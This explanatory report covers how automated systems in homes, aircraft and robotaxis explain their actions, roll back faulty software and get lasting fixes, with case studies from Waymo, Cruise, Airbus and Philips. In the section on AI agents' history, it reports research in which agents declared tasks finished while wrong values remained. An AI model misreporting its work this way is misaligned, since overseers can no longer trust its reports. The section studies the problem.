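Explaining a system's action to one occupant can reveal private information about another. In an example from the 2021 paper by Sadeghi and colleagues, Bob tries to raise the living-room blinds, but the system blocks him because Alice is watching a film on a projector. Giving Bob the full reason would reveal where Alice is and what she is doing.

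Explaining why a device acted can reveal what someone else in the home was doing. This hardly matters if Bob and his partner are both at home. It matters more if Bob is away and asks why the bedroom heating came on at 2 a.m., and the system replies that the motion sensor detected someone. A person who wants to monitor a partner could ask such questions every day and build a diary of the partner's movements.

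Leaving out names often doesn't hide who is involved. In a home with two residents, "another resident's setting has priority" identifies the other resident. SmartEx's short version hides the content of a rule from guests but still names its author. Averages can also reveal too much. If the two flats in a house average 18 °C and yours is at 16 °C, the other must be at 20 °C. In the block of ten, a tenant at 14 °C can work out only that the other nine flats average about 18.4 °C.

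The system can tell people what they can do without giving the reason for a restriction. From the message "The blinds are on a shared setting until 22:00", residents learn when they can raise the blinds. The operator can also refuse questions about rooms that the person asking doesn't use, and tell residents when someone asks about their rooms. Residents should agree on these limits before a dispute. Fire and gas alarms need an exception, because everyone in the building has to know where the danger is.

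If an explanation is too vague to show whose settings take priority, residents can't challenge that priority. Bob has reason to object if Alice's settings always override his. A monthly count, such as "your request was overridden in nine of ten conflicts", would show him the imbalance without revealing when Alice was at home.

### Waymo's account of the blackout

After an incident in a public place, most of the people affected are not the company's customers and have no app for asking it questions. They rely on what the company publishes and what officials can get it to disclose.

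A few days after the San Francisco blackout, Waymo explained in a blog post that its cars' requests for confirmation at dark traffic signals had created a backlog. It promised to give the cars more information about outages, revise its emergency plans and update its training for emergency crews. It named the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals as "the primary contributors to city-wide gridlock". In the post, Waymo did not say how many cars had stopped or how long the delays lasted, did not mention the blocked emergency crews and did not apologize.

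On 6 January 2026, a judge at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) sent Waymo questions that covered most of these gaps. At a conference three days later, Waymo's lawyer declined to give even the number of stoppages. According to the CPUC's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026), he argued that the number was a trade secret because anyone who combined it with a map of the dark signals could work out how heavily Waymo uses its fleet. The judge asked twice how a number alone could be confidential, and pointed out that the commission had not ruled on the claim.

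A representative of the city's taxi workers replied that the public's need to know about an emergency overrides any such claim. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that a union representing rideshare drivers called for public disclosure of investigations into Waymo incidents. Both groups compete with robotaxis for work, but their argument doesn't depend on that.

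The judge's *E-Mail Ruling Party Responses to Questions from January 6, 2026 E-Mail Ruling* (Mason, 2026) then required any company that objected to answering in public to file a motion with detailed facts supporting each claim, a redacted answer for the public and a complete one under seal. On the deadline, 30 January, Waymo (2026) voluntarily published the count of stoppages but said it was not giving up its claim to keep such data secret in its regular reports.

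Waymo's concern was partly justified, because the filing also revealed how many of its vehicles had operated in the affected area. But competitors can learn little about ordinary business from figures for one exceptional day, and emergency planners could see from them the scale of the problem. The filing did not give the length of the stoppages, but it explained that passengers in a stopped car should stay seated with their belts on, though they may get out if they judge it best.

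### The hearing of 2 March 2026

City officials had more specific questions at the March hearing.

| Question | Post of December 2025 | Answer by the end of the hearing |
|---|---|---|
| How many times did cars stop? | Not given | 1,593 stoppages |
| How long did they block traffic? | Not given | Declined |
| How many remote staff are there? | Not given | About 70, but no figure for that evening |
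| How many more staff for surges? | Not given | No number |
| When will capacity increase? | Not given | Declined |
| Will cars obey the city's "avoid the area" alerts automatically? | Not mentioned | No commitment, but willing to discuss it |

Accounts of Waymo's answer about staffing differ. SFCTA says Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, or one for every 43. Both can be right, because a national total doesn't show how many operators were on duty that evening or how many were helping cars in San Francisco.

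The officials wanted the details because they had to deal with the stalled cars. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. San Francisco also has to rely on what the company tells it when planning for the next earthquake or blackout, because only the state can regulate robotaxis.

One Waymo representative said he didn't have the number of additional staff at hand and could not commit during the meeting to using the city's alerts. Another said the company analyses demand and can bring in more remote staff when it rises. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo did not suspend the service at once because its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations. That is a good reason to finish trips in progress, but it doesn't explain why the company kept accepting new ones.

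In January, Waymo's lawyer described stops in front of emergency vehicles as few and "of short duration", although the city later reported that an ambulance had been delayed by 40 minutes. The company's tone had changed by March, when it apologised and took "full responsibility for the communication gaps", as Wang reports.

### Cruise's incomplete account in 2023

An earlier case shows the possible consequences of an incomplete account. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

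Cruise's early public statements described the collision but left out the dragging. The company met California DMV officials the day after the collision. The DMV later said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, while Cruise said it had played the full recording. On 24 October, the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles.

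Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In its report, published in January 2024, the firm concluded that staff had meant the video to show officials the dragging and did not point it out themselves. A poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing it. The firm found that the evidence did not establish that staff intended to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

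Later findings were harsher. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation by NHTSA. The report had omitted the dragging. The company paid three penalties:

- $112,500 to the CPUC, for withholding information
- $1.5 million to NHTSA, for incomplete crash reports
- $500,000 as a criminal fine, under an agreement that deferred prosecution

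Cruise's fines of about $2.1 million were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing its permits was more serious, because it could no longer run driverless cars in California.

Waymo refused openly, so officials knew what information was missing and could demand it, as the CPUC did. Cruise's account seemed complete, so its readers had no reason to ask whether the car had moved a second time. An operator that has to leave something out should therefore say so.

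### Legal rights to an explanation

Few of the people in these examples have a clear legal right to an explanation. The strongest general right comes from Article 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under it, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation uses their personal data to make a solely automated decision about them that has legal or similarly significant effects.

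In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that a complex formula is not an adequate explanation. The organisation must describe, in terms the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied. A counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how different data would have changed the result, may be enough. An organisation that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the organisation's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

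A tenant would have a good case for an explanation if software automatically cut off her heating because of unpaid rent. The people in the two cold flats have a weaker case, because a court might not regard a valve setting as a decision about a person. A cyclist stuck behind a robotaxi almost certainly has no right to an explanation. The United Kingdom rewrote its version of these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but organisations must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them contest the result.

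Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, but it excludes those in the Act's critical infrastructure category. That category covers safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so the right is missing where much of the automation in homes, buildings and city services runs.

The United States has no general federal right to an explanation of an automated decision. California rules that businesses must follow from January 2027 let consumers ask how automated technology reached a significant decision about them, such as one on a loan, a job or a home. These rules don't cover a car's decision to stop at a dark traffic signal.

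People can also ask a public agency for records a company has given it, but the company can object. In 2022, Waymo sued the DMV to stop it from releasing details of the company's technology in response to such a request. The court sided with Waymo, according to Engadget's *Court rules that Waymo can keep its robotaxi emergency protocols a secret*.

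## Rolling back software, settings and physical effects

If an update caused the cold flats, putting the old version back removes the bug, but the flats are still at 14 °C and any settings the update changed may still be wrong.

### Four things that may need reversing

| What changed | How the operator reverses it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program version | Reinstall the earlier version | The old version can't read data that the new one has converted |
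| Settings | Restore the saved values | The backup erases changes that tenants have asked for since |
| Learned model or agent memory | Load an earlier copy | The model learns the fault again from last week's records |
| Physical world | Heat, cool, move or reconnect things until they reach the wanted state | The flats take hours to warm, and a burst pipe stays burst |

The program, the settings and the model are data, so the operator can restore them exactly if it kept a copy, but it can't restore a room's temperature this way. These three and the physical state of the building also depend on one another. For example, an old program may misbehave with new settings.

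### How a two-partition update reverts itself

Many connected devices have room for two complete copies of their software, each in its own area of storage, or partition. The device runs from one partition and installs updates in the other. Suppose the heating controller runs version 5 from partition A, and version 6 arrives:

1. The controller writes version 6 to partition B while version 5 continues to run the heating.
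2. It checks the maker's digital signature, which shows that the new copy is genuine and complete.
3. It selects B for the next start, allows three attempts, and restarts.
4. The bootloader, a small program that starts the device, uses up one attempt and starts version 6.
5. Version 6 runs a health check. If it passes, the controller marks version 6 as good and keeps using it.
6. If the check fails or the software freezes, a hardware timer restarts the controller. After three failures, the bootloader starts version 5 from A again.

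A power cut during installation damages only the copy in B, and nobody has to visit the building after a failed update. Three failed attempts of five minutes each would leave the heating without control for 15 minutes, and at −10 °C outside, the block from the earlier examples would cool by about 0.2 °C. A robotaxi can't lose its controller for even a second on the road, so it has to install updates while parked.

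The health check determines which faults the device can catch. If it confirms only that the program has started, a version that drops two flats from the list of valves will pass. A better check opens each valve in turn and waits for the pipe behind it to warm. But stricter checks also reject some good updates. If the controller must reach the maker's server to pass, an internet outage during the restart will make it roll back a good version.

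Some faults appear too late for any health check. A program that slowly runs out of memory and crashes after 30 hours will pass a ten-minute test. Staff can still switch back to version 5 by hand, because it stays in partition A until the next update overwrites it. If version 7 arrives the following day, they can no longer do so. The averaging rule would also pass a health check, because the software does exactly what its designers wrote.

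Two partitions don't protect anything that both versions share, such as the bootloader or the stored data.

### What blocks a return to the old version

Changes in data format often obstruct a rollback. Suppose version 5 stores target temperatures in whole degrees and version 6 converts them to tenths of a degree, so that 19 becomes 190. If the controller goes back to version 5, it reads a target of 190 °C and never turns the heating off. To avoid this, version 6 can work on a copy and leave the original data alone, although the original will then lack any later changes. Alternatively, the maker can release a version that reads both formats before the one that converts the data, so that the operator can always go back one release.

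Differences in hardware can also block a rollback. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 controllers have a newer circuit board, with a radio chip that version 5 doesn't support. Rolling back the whole fleet would fix 950 controllers and cut the other 50 off from their valves. The operator needs a list of which board is in which building before it sends the command.

Security rules sometimes forbid a return to old software versions. An attacker who can't forge software might install a genuine old version to reopen a hole that the maker has closed. Some devices therefore store a minimum version number in memory that only allows it to increase, and the bootloader refuses anything lower. GCVE, a database of security flaws, lists a flaw in the firmware of the Hue Bridge Pro, a home lighting hub, that leaves a critical function without authentication. An owner who went back to a version with such a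 flaw might fix a bug but expose the lights to intruders.

If a device refuses older software versions, the maker can rebuild the old program with the security fix and give it a higher version number. The device then accepts it as an upgrade, even though it restores the old behaviour. This takes development time, and normally only the maker can sign the result. A housing association that depends on a vendor should therefore ask, before an incident, how long this would take.

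### The A320 reversion of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 on JetBlue flight 1230 pitched down without a command. The autopilot stayed on, the aircraft briefly lost a little height, and the rest of the flight was uneventful. Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need.

The weakness was in the elevator aileron computer, which helps to control pitch and roll. According to Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), it affected one type of this computer when it ran software version L104. In the worst case, the elevator could move by itself and overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier versions did not have the problem, so Airbus told airlines to return to the previous one, L103+, before the next flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made this compulsory in an emergency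 directive the same day, 28 November.

The work depended on the hardware:

- If both the aircraft and its computers could load software, mechanics uploaded L103+ to the two computers in turn and checked the part number after each.
- If either could not, mechanics had to replace both computers.

Airbus allowed three work-hours per aircraft, or 18,000 for 6,000 aircraft, and airlines did most of the work in about three days. By 1 December, fewer than 100 of around 6,000 potentially affected aircraft were still waiting, according to Airbus (2025). The US aviation regulator, the FAA, covers 2,007 aircraft in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), and about 550 of them might need the change. It put labour at $255 per aircraft but had no firm figure for parts.

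Aircraft that needed new computers took longer to return to service. ch-aviation (2025) reported that the software change took a few hours at most and could happen between flights, while some older aircraft needed a hardware fix. Avianca, a Colombian airline, was still refusing bookings for dates up to 8 December, according to ARY News' *6,000 A320 jets now modified, says Airbus*.

EASA allowed one exception to the rule about the next flight, which let an airline fly an unmodified aircraft without passengers, for up to three flights, to a place that could do the work. The aircraft had to stay on routes that didn't need special approval for flying far from a diversion airport.

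The documents had to be rolled back too. The parts catalogue still restricted which computers mechanics could interchange, so Airbus told airlines to disregard those limits until it could amend the catalogue. EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July, also orders airlines to amend the flight manuals of affected aircraft. A housing association has the same problem on a smaller scale if the caretaker's instructions describe screens that the old software version doesn't have.

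Several things made this rollback easy. The older software was available and could be installed on the computers. An aircraft on the ground is in a safe state, and the one that had pitched down had already landed, so there was no physical effect left to reverse. The regulators also acted without a complete explanation. EASA described the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor", but the rollback took just three work-hours, and not doing it risked the loss of an aircraft.

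Airbus' alert describes L104 as supporting a package called "Safety Beyond Standard", so airlines that went back to L103+ may have lost that support. The July directive lets airlines install later computers that don't have the weakness, so they don't have to stay on L103+.

### The Hue Bridge Pro update of June 2026

The Hue Bridge Pro connects a home's lights, switches and phone app. Ars Technica's *Firmware update bricks Hue Bridge Pro devices; Philips gives free replacements* (2026) reported that some bridges stopped responding and showed a red light after Philips released firmware version 2071353020 in early June 2026. Restarting the bridges didn't help, and neither the app nor the light switches could control the lights.

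Philips counted fewer than 100 dead bridges worldwide, according to Hueblog's *Philips Hue Fixes Hue Bridge Pro Update Bug* (2026). The fault occurred only when owners installed the update in a particular way, and Philips replaced the bridges free of charge, even those out of warranty, according to Engadget's *Philips offers free replacements after update bricked smart lighting hubs*. In July, the company released a version that prevents the "unrecoverable state" described in its release note. This protects working bridges, but a bridge that no longer starts can't install it.

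A new bridge also doesn't restore the old settings. Hueblog's *Firmware Update May Cause the Hue Bridge Pro to Stop Working* (2026) criticizes Philips for offering no backup feature, although some homes have more than 100 lights, a dozen or two accessories, and their own scenes and automations. At two minutes each, setting up 100 lights again would take over three hours, not counting accessories, scenes and automations. Some owners went back to their older bridge while they waited, according to T3's *Philips Hue update breaks Hue Bridge Pro for some users*.

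Airlines rolled back software on thousands of aircraft within days because they could still load the old version, but nobody could do this for a group of fewer than 100 lighting hubs. For a small device that can fail completely, an operator can keep a spare and a written or exported copy of the settings. The spare should stay on the old version until the new one has run safely elsewhere.

### Restoring settings and learned models

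Restoring a whole backup of settings can undo changes that had nothing to do with the incident. Suppose an update on Monday alters 20 valve limits. On Wednesday, a tenant with a new baby asks for a warmer bedroom, and the caretaker raises its target to 21 °C. If the operator restores Sunday's backup on Friday, the valve limits are corrected, but the caretaker's change is also lost and the bedroom gets colder.

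A log that records the old value, the new value and the author of each change lets staff reverse only the 20 changes that came from the update. They still have to check for conflicts. If the caretaker adjusted one of those 20 limits by hand on Thursday, someone has to decide which value is right.

A learned model may continue training after the rollback and pick up the fault again. Suppose the controller retrains every night on the last 30 days of records, and the fault lasted seven days. Those days make up 23 per cent of its training data, so the restored model may gradually learn to treat cold flats as normal. The operator has to remove the bad week from the training data or pause training until that week is more than 30 days old. The operator also has to restore the matching version of any program that prepares the model's inputs, since a model trained on degrees Celsius will fail if it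 receives tenths of a degree.

### Saving a consistent checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved state to which a system can return. When several devices work together, their saved states must be consistent with one another. *A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sridhar, Ivanov and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of consistency.

The software's state is consistent if no process has recorded receiving a message that its sender has not yet recorded sending. Suppose the gateway's checkpoint from 02:00 includes a command to close a valve by a further 10 per cent, but the controller's checkpoint from 01:55 was taken before it sent the command. If staff restore both, the controller sends the command again and the valve closes too far. To find a consistent pair, staff may have to try older and older checkpoints, which is called the domino effect.

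An estimate of the physical state is consistent if all its values come from the same instant. A record that combines the flat's temperature at 01:00 with the boiler's output at 02:00 does not describe the system at any single moment. If the system has several control loops, the values from all of them must come from the same instant.

The two kinds of state also need different treatment after a fault. Software can roll back to a checkpoint and start again from there, but the physical process has moved on. Sridhar and colleagues therefore roll the physical estimate forward. The controller takes the last good estimate and works out what its own commands since then should have done. For a simple linear system, the formula is:

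*x*(*k*) = *A*ᴺ *x*(*k* − *N*) + the sum, for *i* = 1 to *N*, of *A*ⁱ⁻¹ *B* *u*(*k* − *i*)

Here *x*(*k* − *N*) is the estimate saved *N* steps ago, *u* is the command at each step, *A* describes how the state changes by itself, and *B* describes the effect of a command.

For a flat, *x* is the gap between indoor and outdoor temperature. With a time constant of 40 hours and hourly steps, *A* is 0.975. If an hour of full heating is assumed to add 1 °C, *B* is 1. The sensor froze at midnight, when the flat was at 19 °C and it was −10 °C outside, a gap of 29 °C. The saved commands show one hour of full heating followed by two hours with the radiator off. The gap goes from 29 to 29.3, then 28.6, then 27.9, so the flat should be at about 17.9 °C at 3 a.m., although the sensor still reads 19 °C.

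This works only if the checkpoint is older than the fault. If an intruder began forging readings at 10 p.m., the midnight checkpoint contains a false value. The estimate also misses anything the controller didn't command, such as an open window. Its error can grow with time, so Sridhar and colleagues calculate how long a system can rely on the estimate and stop using it after that. Their method mainly suits temporary problems, such as losing a satellite signal in a tunnel. On a simulated ground robot, it gave smaller errors than a standard estimator that used no checkpoints.

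### Steering the physical state back

Rolling an estimate forward lets the controller know how cold the flat is, but doesn't warm it. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines recovery more strictly. Recovery begins when the physical state fails a stated condition, and aims to bring the system to a state that meets it. The system may also have to keep meeting the condition for some time afterwards. For a self-driving car, the paper's example is being stopped on the shoulder of the road. For the block, the condition might be that every flat stays at 18 °C or above until morning.

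Lu and colleagues wrote the definition with attacks in mind, but it applies equally to a bug or a bad rule. They call recovery "shallow" if the system keeps its usual controller, perhaps ignoring a faulty sensor, and "deep" if it switches to a controller built for recovery, as the Simplex architecture does. Lu and colleagues found only 30 relevant papers from 2014 to 2023, far fewer than exist on detecting attacks.

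Physical recovery takes time even when everything works. Suppose a room has fallen to 12 °C, and its radiator at full power would eventually bring it to 26 °C. Assume a time constant of 10 hours for this one room. After *t* hours its temperature is:

*T* = 26 − 14 × e^(−*t*/10)

The room reaches 19 °C when the remaining gap has halved from 14 to 7 °C, which takes 10 ln 2, or about 6.9 hours. If staff restore the old software at 3 a.m., the room is warm just before 10 a.m., and the tenant is hardly better off until then.

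An electric heater is a compensating action that shortens the wait. If the room would eventually settle at 33 °C with the heater on, it reaches 19 °C in 10 ln 1.5 ≈ 4.1 hours. Someone then has to turn the heater off, or the room will overheat.

Compensating actions can cause new problems when many people need them at once. For example, 1,000 homes with 2 kW electric heaters that normally run 40 per cent of the time draw an average of 800 kW. After a long power cut every home is cold, so all the heaters start together and draw 2,000 kW. If the local line can carry only 1,000 kW, reconnecting every home at once will trip it again.

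The grid company could instead reconnect 500 homes first. Once they are warm, their load falls to 400 kW, which leaves room for 300 more homes. When those have warmed up too, the 800 homes draw 640 kW, and the remaining 360 kW is enough for 180 more. The last 20 homes wait for a fourth round.

Some effects can't be reversed. A tenant can claim the cost of running a heater but can't undo a cold night, and a patient whose ambulance arrived 40 minutes late may never recover. So the operator should find out what the automation has already done before deciding that a rollback is enough. For a robotaxi fleet, that includes finding every car still stopped in the road, since restoring the driving software doesn't by itself move the cars.

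### Why cleaning an AI agent's history can make things worse

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling software tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. A housing association might use one to handle heating complaints, with permission to read sensors and set valves. If the agent keeps notes between complaints, a mistaken note about one flat can affect its decisions weeks later.

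Research has paid little attention to undoing errors in an agent's memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found more on storing and retrieving information than on governing or recovering it. The review calls rollback "the rarest capability", though it does not claim to cover every work in the field. Deleting a wrong note is not always enough, because the agent may have copied it into summaries. To find the copies, the operator needs a record of where each item came from.

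A tempting shortcut is to edit the agent's history so that the mistake no longer appears. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this by freezing agents in the middle of a task, changing their history and letting another model continue. In the first experiment, they used 319 situations in which an agent had saved a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. They measured how many of the next few items the new model got right:

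- A truthful note that named the error and gave the correct value raised the share from 51 to 66 per cent, compared with an empty note of the same length.
- A false record, in which the agent appeared to have saved the correct value already, lowered it from 50 to 44 per cent, compared with the unedited history.

Both versions contained the right answer. The false record may have hurt because the item looked finished and the model therefore didn't return to it. But the two edits also differed in other ways. For example, the note appeared as a message from the user, and the false record as the agent's own action.

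The second experiment used simulated everyday apps. After an agent wrote to a database, the researchers varied the message about the write and whether the change was actually in the database. The table shows the share of tasks that the next model completed.

| Message to the agent | Change missing | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| "It failed" | 45% | 38% |
| "It succeeded" | 28% | 49% |

The true message gave the better result in each case. These figures combine two models. Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the experiment with six more models, and the pattern met their chosen threshold for certainty in six of the eight total.

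None of these tasks involved physical equipment, and the researchers created the mismatches in the second experiment. But agents also produced such mismatches unprompted in the runs that supplied the first experiment. They declared 1,074 tasks finished, and in 393 of them (37 per cent) a wrong value remained that the agent's own record showed had been saved.

Suppose the heating agent set a valve to 5 per cent instead of 50. Staff who restore its memory should add a note such as "This valve is still at 5 per cent because of an earlier mistaken command. It should be at 50." If they only deleted the record of the command, the agent would have no sign that the valve is nearly closed.

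### How a restored agent can repeat a physical action

Restoring an agent from a checkpoint also erases its memory of everything it did after that checkpoint. Suppose the pressure in a heating circuit is 1.0 bar and should be 1.5. The agent saves a checkpoint, then tells a pump to add enough water to raise the pressure by 0.5 bar. The pump does so, but the connection fails before the agent receives confirmation. When the operator restores the checkpoint, the agent still has the task pending and no record of having done it, so it orders the same dose again. This raises the pressure to 2.0 bar. Two more doses would raise it to 3.0 bar, at which the safety valves on many boilers open.

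The command "fill to 1.5 bar" would have been safe to repeat, because the pump does nothing if the pressure is already right. Engineers call such a command idempotent. Where a command can't be made idempotent, ordinary software can attach a unique number to each request so that the device ignores duplicates.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that numbering requests works less well with language models. A restored agent writes its request again and may change the wording or the amount. If it does, a number calculated from the first request won't match the second. They also note that agent software often keeps no record of which actions have already taken effect.

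Their study of 95 failed runs suggests that restoring the agent would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would follow again. A language model made these judgements, and the runs involved digital tasks, so the proportions may differ for agents that control buildings.

*ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Huawei system that keeps the record of physical actions outside the agent. Each device function has a contract that states when the agent may use it, what effect it should have, what evidence proves the effect, and what may happen after an interruption. The agent proposes actions, and a separate program checks them against the contract and the record before passing them to the device.

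If the pump's reply never arrives, that program lists the dose as unresolved, and the agent can't clear the entry by changing its plan. The next step depends on the evidence:

- If the pressure gauge reads 1.5 bar, the program accepts the dose as done.
- If a reliable gauge still reads 1.0 bar, the agent may try again, provided the contract allows a retry.
- If the gauge is offline, the agent has to look for other evidence or stop.

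The system treats a repair differently from a retry. If the pump raised the pressure to 1.5 bar and a leak later lowered it, topping up again is a legitimate new action. The contract should still limit how often the system can top up, because a circuit that needs water every day has a leak that a person should find.

In simulated tests with industrial processes, household devices and robot arms, ADF-EA completed all 14 scenarios it was supposed to complete in the main comparison without sending a forbidden command. In the household tests, agents carried out all three required repairs and did not improperly repeat any action when evidence remained missing. However, Li and colleagues were testing their own system, and simulations are more predictable than real building equipment.

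The protection also assumes that every relevant command goes through the program and that the contracts are right. A caretaker who tops up the circuit by hand bypasses the program. The contracts also need timely evidence. A pressure gauge responds within seconds, but a room takes hours to warm, so a contract that waits for the room temperature would leave every heating command unresolved all night. Checking the temperature of the radiator pipe instead would resolve these commands much sooner.

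## Making a fix that lasts

A rollback removes a new bug but brings back any faults in the old version. If last month's heating software also had the averaging rule, the two flats will go cold again in the next hard frost. To prevent that, the operator has to change the system and then check whether the change worked.

### Symptoms, defects and goals

An operator can suppress a symptom, correct a defect or re-align the system. Re-alignment means changing an automation's goals, priorities or rules so that it does what operators and residents want. The table applies this to the cold flats and to a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus.

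| Type of change | Block of flats | Robotaxi and school bus |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the symptom | Leave electric heaters in the two flats | Keep the cars parked at school-run times |
| Correct a defect | Put the two flats back on the list of valves | Predict more accurately what the bus will do |
| Re-align | Replace the average target with a minimum for each flat | Put waiting for the bus above keeping out of its way |

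Suppressing the symptom, for example by giving tenants heaters, is often right for one night. If it goes on for months, it can hide the fault, because the tenants stop complaining while the controller still ignores their flats.

Re-alignment is harder than fixing a bug because it may leave someone worse off. The ten flats averaged 18 °C on the cold night. If heating each flat by a degree takes the same amount of gas, the controller could keep all ten at 18 °C without using more gas, but the eight tenants at 19 °C would each lose a degree. Keeping those eight at 19 °C and raising the other two to 18 °C would take about 3 per cent more heat when it is −10 °C outside. Software tests can't determine which option is fairer, so the housing association has to ask the tenants.

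### The release that made robotaxis pass school buses

In Texas, as in other US states, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a folding sign on its side. They must wait until the children have got on or off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early.

Waymo gave the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted on 10 December. Its software already had features to keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and these had not caused the problem before. A release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to clear the way.

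A change in the car's predictions, for better or worse, can reverse its decision even if its priorities stay the same. In an invented example, *p* is the estimated probability that the car is blocking the bus. Waiting has a penalty of 10*p*, driving on has a penalty of 3, and the car chooses the option with the lower penalty. At *p* = 0.1, the penalty for waiting is 1, so the car waits. If a new release estimates *p* = 0.6 for the same scene, the penalty for waiting is 6, so the car drives past the children.

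Engineers could correct this model's prediction, but that fix lasts only until another release gets it wrong again. Raising the penalty for driving on from 3 to 8 keeps the car still up to *p* = 0.8. A rule that forbids moving while the stop arm is out keeps it still for every value of *p*.

Waymo's fix was this last kind of re-alignment, although a change in prediction had triggered the fault. According to the recall report, the updated software no longer prioritises moving out of the way over staying still for a school bus. This fix should keep working after future changes to the predictions, provided the car recognises the bus and its signals.

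### From the first event to the recall

On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo's monitoring detected this, and nobody issued a citation. The company later identified it as the first known case. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* gives the same date for an Atlanta incident reported in the news, but the recall report doesn't connect the two.

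In Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped school bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. In response to a report of the incident, NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

During October, Waymo's engineers investigated why its cars were passing school buses more often, found the conflict and wrote a software change. On 30 October, its Field Safety Committee decided to release the change as a hotfix, outside the normal schedule. After validation, Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The decision came 38 days after the first known event, and the last car had the update 18 days later. The recall report doesn't mention rolling back to the pre-20 August release in the meantime.

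The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during bus hours until it could show that the problem was solved, but Waymo refused. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes the district's police chief as saying that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment". On 24 November, Topka, an NHTSA official, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during those hours or planned to (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo kept driving, but when it later faced faults on flooded roads and in construction zones, it restricted its cars while it worked on a remedy.

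Waymo had other choices besides stopping and carrying on. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman suggests that the company could have put safety drivers in the cars, or avoided school buses by using the online apps that track them. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, is a critic of Waymo here, but either measure would have cost the company less than a shutdown and would have protected children even if the hotfix failed.

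On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided to issue a recall after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update, so it did not change how they drove. It did put the defect, the dates and the remedy on the public record.

### Violations after the remedy

The cars went on passing school buses. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January 2026. (The 13th was a Saturday, so either that date is wrong or the bus was on a special trip.)

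The best account of any of them is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates accidents but doesn't regulate. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo.

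The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove on past the extended stop arms. The car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

The hotfix may have worked as intended that morning. The car stopped and stayed put until a person gave it wrong information. NTSB has not said why the assistant answered "No" and has not yet determined a probable cause. But a repair to the driving software could not have prevented this error, because it came from remote assistance, which is also part of the system. NHTSA had already asked on 3 December, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), how the software or the remote staff decide that a car may proceed past a stopped school bus.

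A wrong "no" is the worse mistake, because it can send the car towards a child, while a wrong "yes" only delays it. Suppose a fleet's assistants get this question 200 times a week about buses that really are loading, and answer wrongly 1 per cent of the time. Two cars a week then drive past a loading bus. If the car moves only after two people have independently said "no", that falls to about one car a year, though the gain is much smaller if both people see the same blurred image. A company could also keep the car still whenever its own cameras detect a stop arm, whatever the assistant answers, but the car would then sometimes get stuck behind a bus with a broken arm.

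The NTSB also mentions a 14 January incident involving a bus on a special-needs route. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reports another incident on 25 March.

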